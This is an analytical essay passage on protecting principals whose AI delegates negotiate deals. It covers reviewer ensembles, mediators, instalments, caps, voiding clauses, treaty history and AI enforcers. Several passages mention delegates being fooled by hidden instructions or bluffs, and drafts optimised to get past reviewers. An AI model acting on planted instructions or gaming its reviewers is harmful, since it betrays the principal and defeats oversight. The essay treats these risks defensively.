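Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring how often reviewers make the same errors on a small set of cases with trusted answers. For a treaty, experts could write 100 flawed drafts that the reviewers have never seen. If none gets past all the reviewers, the principal can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such drafts would. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues for measuring shared errors on outputs that another system has optimised against the reviewers, rather than inferring that reviewers are independent because they come from different developers. The principal should therefore also hire a hostile team to keep rewriting the practice drafts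 until they get past the reviewers.

A report with no objections is harder for ratifiers to check than an objection, which they can check by reading the clause. A clean report might also make them careless. Suppose they would catch 30% of bad deals by themselves but only 5% after a clean report. If 15% of bad deals get past the reviewers, about 14% get past everyone, compared with 70% if there were no reviewers. But if the counterparty always uses a flaw that the reviewers can't see, 95% get past everyone, which is worse than having no reviewers. Ratifiers could reduce this danger by reading the draft and recording their own concerns before they open the report.

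Ratifiers also need a way to question the review. In Forethought's sketch of AI arbitration, either party can pay a small fee to have an AI reconsider a case in more depth, or a larger fee to involve human auditors. Ratifiers could have a similar right to a deeper review of particular clauses, but free of charge, since a poor group has as much to lose as a rich one.

### One neutral mediator for both sides

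Forethought proposes that a neutral AI mediator replace direct haggling between the two delegates. Each side would tell the mediator what it would accept, and the mediator would then suggest deals to both without revealing what either side had told it.

Having a mediator talk to each delegate separately would remove several weaknesses that AI delegates have shown. A delegate that never receives the other side's messages can't fall for its bluffs, fake warmth or hidden instructions. It also can't reveal its budget to the seller. The mediator could find trades that neither delegate would have risked suggesting, as the conciliators between Timor-Leste and Australia did by meeting each side separately.

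A party can still lie to the mediator. In the US–China example, each country would accept as little as 100 units out of 10,000, and a mediator that always chose the middle of the bargaining zone would give each 5,000. If one country claimed that it needed 4,000, the mediator would give it 6,950. If both claimed to need more than 5,000, the mediator would find no deal.

Forethought acknowledges that such lies will sometimes benefit the liar, and hopes for a design in which they rarely do or are hard to plan. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that some loss is unavoidable in a sale when both sides' limits are private, either side can walk away and nobody subsidises the deal. Suppose the landowner's and the buyer's limits are each equally likely to be anywhere between $60,000 and $100,000. To keep both sides honest, even the best mediator would have to refuse any sale where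 the buyer's limit was less than $10,000 above the owner's. These refusals would lose about 16% of the possible surplus on average.

Both parties also have to trust the same mediator. Someone who breaks into it learns both reservation points, and someone who controls it can decide how to divide the surplus. A small bias in a mediator that everyone uses would affect every settlement it arranged, while the same bias in a delegate would hurt only one principal. Forethought proposes that a trusted third party run the mediator or, when the stakes are higher, that the mediator use transparent code with cryptographic protection, but says the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't possible today.

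The parties could test the mediator for favouritism by running it twice on the same facts with their names swapped. That would reveal a bias toward one party but not toward certain values, since a mediator might undervalue wilderness whoever asked for it. Each side should therefore still send the proposal to its own reviewers, which should run on different models from the mediator.

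## Staged, escrowed and renegotiable commitments

A bad settlement can get past a delegate's mandate, the reviewers and the ratifiers. If it takes effect all at once, the principal may discover the mistake only after everything has changed hands. A staged commitment takes effect in parts, with checks or renegotiation between them, so the principal may still be able to stop before handing over everything it promised.

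The landowner could use any of these devices, alone or together:

| Device | In the land sale | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Instalments | She transfers a tenth of the plot each year | Losing everything before anyone notices a flaw |
| Escrow | A lawyer holds the deed and the money until both sides have done their part | A buyer who takes the land and doesn't pay |
| Expiry date | She leases the land for 30 years instead of selling it | Binding her heirs to her mistake |
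| Review conference | The sale stands, but either side can call a meeting after 30 years to revise it | Changes that nobody foresaw |
| Cap | She may sell no more than a tenth of her land | A single mistake that costs her everything |
| Voiding clause | A judge can cancel the sale if it was unwise on what she could have known when she signed | Manipulation and poor reasoning |

### What instalments save

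Suppose a group signs a bad deal that hands over its resources in ten equal parts. After each part, there is an even chance that the group discovers the problem and stops the rest. It always loses the first part, loses the second half of the time, loses the third a quarter of the time, and so on. Its average loss, as a share of the total, is

$$\frac{1}{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}+\dots+\frac{1}{512}\right)\approx 0.20$$

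or about a fifth instead of everything. This assumes that the group can stop the remaining parts, that each part does a tenth of the harm, and that every check is a fresh chance to find the flaw. The saving shrinks quickly if any of those assumptions fails.

| Change to the example | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The chance of discovery after each part is 10% instead of 50% | 65% |
| The first part contains half of the resources | 56% |
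| The group finds the flaw after the first part or never, with equal chances | 55% |
| The other side can force the whole deal through half of the time | 60% |

If a group misses a flaw once and never finds it later, it may be using the same reviewers each time, with the same blind spot. Later checks are more useful if they examine what the first part of the agreement did instead of rereading its text.

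Checks also stop some good deals. If each check wrongly stops a good deal 2% of the time, the group will receive about 91% of that deal on average.

Some concessions also weaken the side that makes them. In Fearon's example of two states separated by a river, a state that gave up its riverbank in the first instalment might be too weak to withhold the second. Concessions that change the balance of power should therefore come late, and both sides should make them at the same time.

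### Starting small

Instalments also let each side test the other. The economist Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models two partners who don't know whether they can trust each other and who jointly choose how much to put at stake. In the best equilibria, they generally start small and raise the stakes over time. Untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at the start. A research summary in the grants database Grantome applies the idea to arms-reduction treaties, which countries usually agree on in phases because a huge agreement would be disastrous for a side that complied while the other cheated.

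The stakes must not rise too fast, or a cheat will wait for them to grow. Suppose a dishonest partner can seize whatever is at stake, but only once, and values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain today. Leaving aside what it earns by cooperating, it does best to cheat immediately if the stakes grow by less than about 11% a year, and to wait if they grow faster. A counterparty that plans for millions of years might value next year's gain at 99.9% of today's. The stakes could then grow by only about 0.1% a year, doubling every 700 years or so, which makes starting small a poor test of a very patient opponent.

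The first stage can also be too small. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma twice for cash. Each player had ten tokens, divided between the two stages, and in each stage could either keep that stage's tokens or give the partner three times as many. An earlier experiment had found that pairs earned most with about a third of the stakes in the first stage. When players could propose the division, they moved towards roughly the same one, and earned more from it than players whose division a computer had chosen at random. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that proposing a sensible first stage may itself be a sign of good intentions, but they leave the question open.

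A tiny first stage reveals little about whether a player will cooperate when more is at stake. Suppose the first stage involves one token and the second involves nine. A selfish player who pretends to be cooperative gives up one token in the first stage and, if that wins the partner's trust, receives 27 from the partner in the second. With four tokens in the first stage and six in the second, the player gives up four and receives at most 18. Similarly, a group that tested its counterparty with one barren asteroid would learn almost nothing about what the counterparty would do with a galaxy.

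A trial can still reveal incompetence. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models buyers who place a trial order to learn whether a supplier in a poorer country can handle a large project. Similarly, a group could first have its delegate negotiate the division of a few star systems, then check whether the delegate had understood what the group wanted.

### Steps that nobody can take back

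Watson's partners can end the relationship if one of them cheats. If the steps are irreversible, each side has a weaker way to punish the other. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two players who each choose a level of cooperation every round and can never lower it. Each player gains from the other's cooperation but loses from its own. One of their examples is disarmament, because a country may find it hard to rebuild complex weapons it has destroyed.

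Irreversibility helps in one way, since neither side can undo the steps it has taken. But if one side stops cooperating, the other can respond only by withholding its own future steps. The two sides therefore have to keep some cooperation in reserve at every stage, because if they moved to full cooperation at once, neither would have anything left to withhold.

In one example, each player's gain in a round is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. Full cooperation is a level of 1, which gives each player 0.5 a round. If each player values the next round at 80% of the present one, the best path they can sustain starts at 0.4 and follows the rule

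$$c_{t+1}=0.4+\frac{c_t^2}{1.6}$$

where *c* is the level of cooperation and *t* is the round.

| Round | Level of cooperation | Share of the possible gain in that round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 90% |
| Limit | 0.80 | 96% |

The level of cooperation never passes 0.8. Close to full cooperation, another step by both players brings almost no net gain, but each could still avoid the loss from its own step by holding back. A level of 0.8 still provides 96% of the possible gain, and the shortfall shrinks as the players become more patient.

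The outcome can be much worse if the loss and gain from each unit of cooperation stay the same at every step. Suppose a player loses 80 for each unit it provides, and the other gains 100. If both value the next round at more than 80% of the present one, they can gradually approach full cooperation. Otherwise, neither cooperates at all.

A delegate that doesn't understand this can badly harm its principal. If the other side persuades it to make its whole concession first as a show of good faith, the principal has nothing left to withhold, and the other side has no reason to do its part unless something else enforces the deal.

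Lockwood and Thomas also found that any degree of reversibility lets players reach full cooperation immediately if they are patient enough. Reversibility makes cheating more tempting, because a player can take back some of its past cooperation, but it also allows harsher punishment, which matters more in their model. Groups dividing space could therefore begin with concessions they can partly withdraw, such as access to a launch site, and leave dismantling ecosystems until later.

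### Caps and later judges

Forethought considers several limits on deals that people might make before advanced AI transforms the economy. One is a cap on how much anyone can commit. If individuals could stake no more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, for example, even a terrible deal would leave them with 90%.

Forethought proposes this for individuals, but judging by its US–China example, a cap could work well for countries too. Suppose each country promises the other 10% of whatever it ends up controlling. The winner of the race would keep about 9,000 units and the loser would have about 1,000. For a country with logarithmic values, this deal is as good as an 87% chance of winning, compared with 50% for racing without a deal and 92.5% for an even split. The capped deal provides 37 of the 42.5 percentage points that an even split would add.

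Suppose a manipulated delegate promises the whole 10% and gets nothing in return. The country is then as well off as if its chance of winning had fallen from 50% to about 49%. In this example, a cap removes almost all of the danger and gives up little insurance. But a country with linear values would lose the equivalent of five percentage points to the same mistake, and it would have had almost nothing to gain from insurance.

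Russia's voucher sales in the 1990s show why limiting how much each person can sell may not be enough. If Russians could have sold only a tenth of their vouchers, they would have kept most of their share of the national wealth. But a single buyer could still have collected a tenth of all the vouchers, and struggling families would have raised less cash. Forethought also mentions a cap on the fraction of resources that anyone can own, which would limit the buyers. Such limits matter more if AI takes over most work, because people who have sold their claims could no longer earn the wealth back.

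Another proposal is a clause that voids a deal if an agreed future AI model decides the deal was poorly conceived, given what was knowable at the time. This would go further than treaty law, and further than ordinary courts, which can cancel extremely unfair contracts but not merely unwise ones. Forethought expects that wiser people with better AI might be able to apply a broader test. It acknowledges that someone would have to choose the judge and the standard, and separate real mistakes from regret about the outcome.

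In a related proposal about moral wagers, the parties choose a developer that both roughly trust, agree in advance on the exact question and the date, and require the developer's model to pass tests of fairness and rigour. Parties to a settlement could choose its judge in the same way. But they would have to bargain over the model and the question, so an exploitable delegate could lose the protection of the clause while negotiating it.

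Cancelling a lopsided deal can also hurt the side it was meant to protect. In the US–China example, a country that signed for 1,000 units has a deal as good as a 75% chance of winning. If a judge voids the deal while the odds are still even, the country goes back to a 50% chance. If it has fallen behind by then, it may be left with almost nothing. The judge should therefore be able to correct the terms as well as cancel the deal.

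Another weakness of voluntary clauses is that the people most likely to sign a disastrous deal are the least likely to ask for protection. Forethought suggests that the law could require a voiding clause in some deals, especially those that commit future income.

### Three treaties and their clocks

Twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. It suspended territorial disputes and kept the continent free of military bases. Seven of the governments claimed territory there, and nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. Article XII allowed any government entitled to attend the treaty's regular meetings to call a review conference once the treaty had been in force for 30 years. Forethought says this provision arguably made the treaty possible.

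The treaty had no end date, though many people thought it would end in 1991. In *Fifty years on*, the historian Peter Beck notes that even two diplomats who had helped negotiate it made this mistake in print. No review took place. The parties marked the anniversary with a declaration celebrating the treaty's success, and agreed on new environmental protections at about the same time.

The default probably mattered a great deal, because a review clause leaves a treaty in force unless the parties agree to change it, while an expiry date ends it unless they agree to renew it. Regular meetings had also let the Antarctic parties adjust their arrangements for 30 years, so they had less need for one large renegotiation. But Antarctica was an easy case in some respects, since it had no permanent residents and neither superpower had yet found anything there worth breaking the treaty for.

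Britain acquired part of Hong Kong permanently and the rest on a lease. China ceded Hong Kong Island to Britain in perpetuity in 1842, after losing the First Opium War, and ceded the tip of the Kowloon peninsula in 1860. On 9 June 1898 the two governments signed a convention that leased Britain the New Territories, which contained most of the colony's land, for 99 years (text in "The World and Japan" Database).

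By the early 1980s, the approaching end of the lease worried investors. Britain had a legal claim to keep the island, but the city depended on the leased land, and China was now far stronger and had never accepted the old treaties as fair. In 1984 Britain agreed to return the whole colony, and did so on 1 July 1997. The expiry of the lease therefore helped end the permanent grants too. China might have recovered Hong Kong without it, but the lease set a deadline for talks.

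China was the weaker signer in 1898, and it benefited from renegotiation because it had become the stronger side. The people of Hong Kong had no delegation in either negotiation. In 1984 China promised to leave their system unchanged for 50 years. Britain declared in 2021 that China was breaking that agreement, but Britain had no practical means of enforcing it.

The Robinson Treaties of 1850 allowed the price to rise after the sale. The Anishinaabe of Lake Huron and Lake Superior gave up their territories to the Crown in return for a yearly payment forever. In the "augmentation clause", reproduced in Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada Says Crown Must Adjust Treaty Payments*, the Crown promised to increase the payment if the land produced enough for the government to do so "without incurring loss". But the clause limited the amount for each person to one pound a year, or whatever further sum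 the monarch might be "graciously pleased to order".

The Crown raised the annuity to that limit, $4 a person, in 1875 and never raised it again. If prices rose by an average of 2% a year, it would have taken about $76 in 2024 to buy what $4 bought in 1875. The Lake Superior group went to court in 2001 and the Lake Huron group in 2014. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), neither Canada nor Ontario denied that the promise had long been broken. The court held that the Crown must consider from time to time whether it can afford an increase, and must use its discretion justly and generously.

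The Lake Huron group had settled for $10 billion in 2023. The Lake Superior group was claiming $126 billion, according to Fasken's *Restoule Decision Finds the Crown Breached Its Promise* (2024). After talks failed, the Crown decided to pay $3.6 billion, less than 3% of the claim. A judge found this amount reasonable in February 2026, according to a notice from Pic Mobert First Nation.

The Robinson augmentation clause was still worth having. Treaty 8 has no such clause, and it pays the Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation $5 a person each year, an amount unchanged since 1899 (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity*). The nation's lawsuit therefore relies on its ancestors' expectation that the benefits would keep their value. But the Robinson clause let the side that owed the money decide when to pay more. A fixed formula, such as an independently audited share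 of revenue from the land, would have given the Anishinaabe a much clearer claim.

### What it costs to reopen a deal

Forethought suggests that an early agreement might cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. This limits the damage from a bad first agreement, but it also removes much of the insurance an early agreement provides, because renegotiation favours whoever has grown stronger, as Hong Kong shows.

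Suppose the US and China postpone dividing the 10,000 units until a later negotiation, and neither knows today who will be ahead by then. The table shows how Nash's formula would divide the units if both have logarithmic values and equally good delegates. The last column gives the guaranteed amount that each country would today consider as good as waiting.

| Odds at the renegotiation | Stronger side gets | Weaker side gets | Equally good guarantee today |
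|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90–10 | 8,850 | 1,150 | 3,190 |
| 99–1 | 9,850 | 150 | 1,230 |

Even at 99–1, the prospect of a later deal is much better than the original race, which is worth only 100 guaranteed units. But if one side can reopen a promise after pulling ahead, that promise protects the other side far less than a permanent one would.

The table also shows why both sides might race before an agreement expires. A country that moved from even odds to 90–10 would gain 3,850 units at the next negotiation, and its rival would lose the same amount. Both would therefore have a strong reason to prepare secretly, even though racing would add nothing to the total. Forethought warns that this might cause the original deal to collapse.

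Limiting how much a review can change would reduce that incentive. If each review could move either share by at most five percentage points, the worst result for either side would be 4,500 units to the other's 5,500, and a guaranteed share of about 4,975 units would be worth as much as the gamble. Ten reviews in the same direction could still take everything from the weaker side, so the treaty would also need a limit on the total change.

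Reopening the terms also gives the other side another chance to manipulate the delegate. If manipulation has a 5% chance of working in each negotiation, the chance that it works at least once in ten is about 40%. Instalments on fixed terms avoid this, because the parties decide whether to continue without bargaining over the price again.

Escrow would discourage cheating if each side could deposit enough to make betrayal unprofitable. But in Forethought's example, each country has only 10 units today and can't deposit future wealth that doesn't exist yet. A country that won the race could gain about 5,000 units by breaking an even split, so losing a deposit of 10 would hardly matter.

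How private deals could be enforced depends largely on how people acquire the new resources. If a government auctions stars, money in escrow could buy a share of them, and twice as much money would buy roughly twice as many. If it gives every citizen an equal "star credit" instead, most wealth may appear only after the deal. Forethought notes that common-law courts generally don't enforce promises of future income from a contract that doesn't yet exist. People would then have to enforce their deals privately or limit them to what they already owned.

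### Who can stop an AI enforcer

AI might enforce promises that escrow cannot. Forethought describes a balance in which two powers grow in proportion and each retaliates against small breaches by the other. This works only if each can observe the other's strength, no single breach is decisive, and both are patient. Each power could also give AI systems control over retaliation, or let them damage that power if it broke the deal. The two powers could also jointly build a military, run by AI systems instructed to enforce the treaty against both.

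*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a milder method, in which a state's AI systems would obey any order that didn't break a particular treaty. A government that relied on AI for its army, intelligence and trade would find it hard to cheat if none of those systems would help. The other side would need proof that the systems worked this way, and the state might still find loopholes in the treaty. Forethought has a similar concern about systems that bind their own side, because outsiders may be unable to check what those systems will do.

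Strong enforcement can make a mistake permanent. In the instalment example, if an AI enforcer delivered all ten parts regardless, the group would lose everything instead of a fifth. An enforcer that had learned the treaty incorrectly might also impose terms that neither side intended. This risk is greater for early deals, since the parties would have had little time to test the technology.

If either side can stop the deal alone, the winner of the race will stop it as soon as it no longer needs the other. If both must agree, a side that benefits from a bad clause can keep it in force. An independent judge could decide instead, but then both sides would try to influence the judge or the company that trained it.

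A pause should at least leave existing ownership in place, so that stopping further transfers doesn't restart the race. The parties could also hand over enforcement in stages. The AI systems might control only a small part of the settlement at first, and get more authority after hostile teams have tested how they handle disputed orders and false reports of cheating.

The value of letting a judge stop a deal depends on how likely each kind of failure is. Suppose the US and China have agreed to an even split, worth 92.5 to each, and a serious flaw would leave one of them with 1 unit, worth zero. Assume that a judge with the power to intervene would find any such flaw and restore the even split. The same power might also let the stronger side escape, which would return both countries to a gamble worth 50. The country at risk would lose 92.5 points if the flaw went uncorrected and 42.5 if the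 stronger side escaped. It should therefore want the judge to have the power if the chance of escape is less than about 2.2 times the chance of the flaw. If the chance of the flaw is 5%, the country could accept up to about an 11% chance of escape. If the judge would catch only half of these flaws, the country should accept no more than about 5%.
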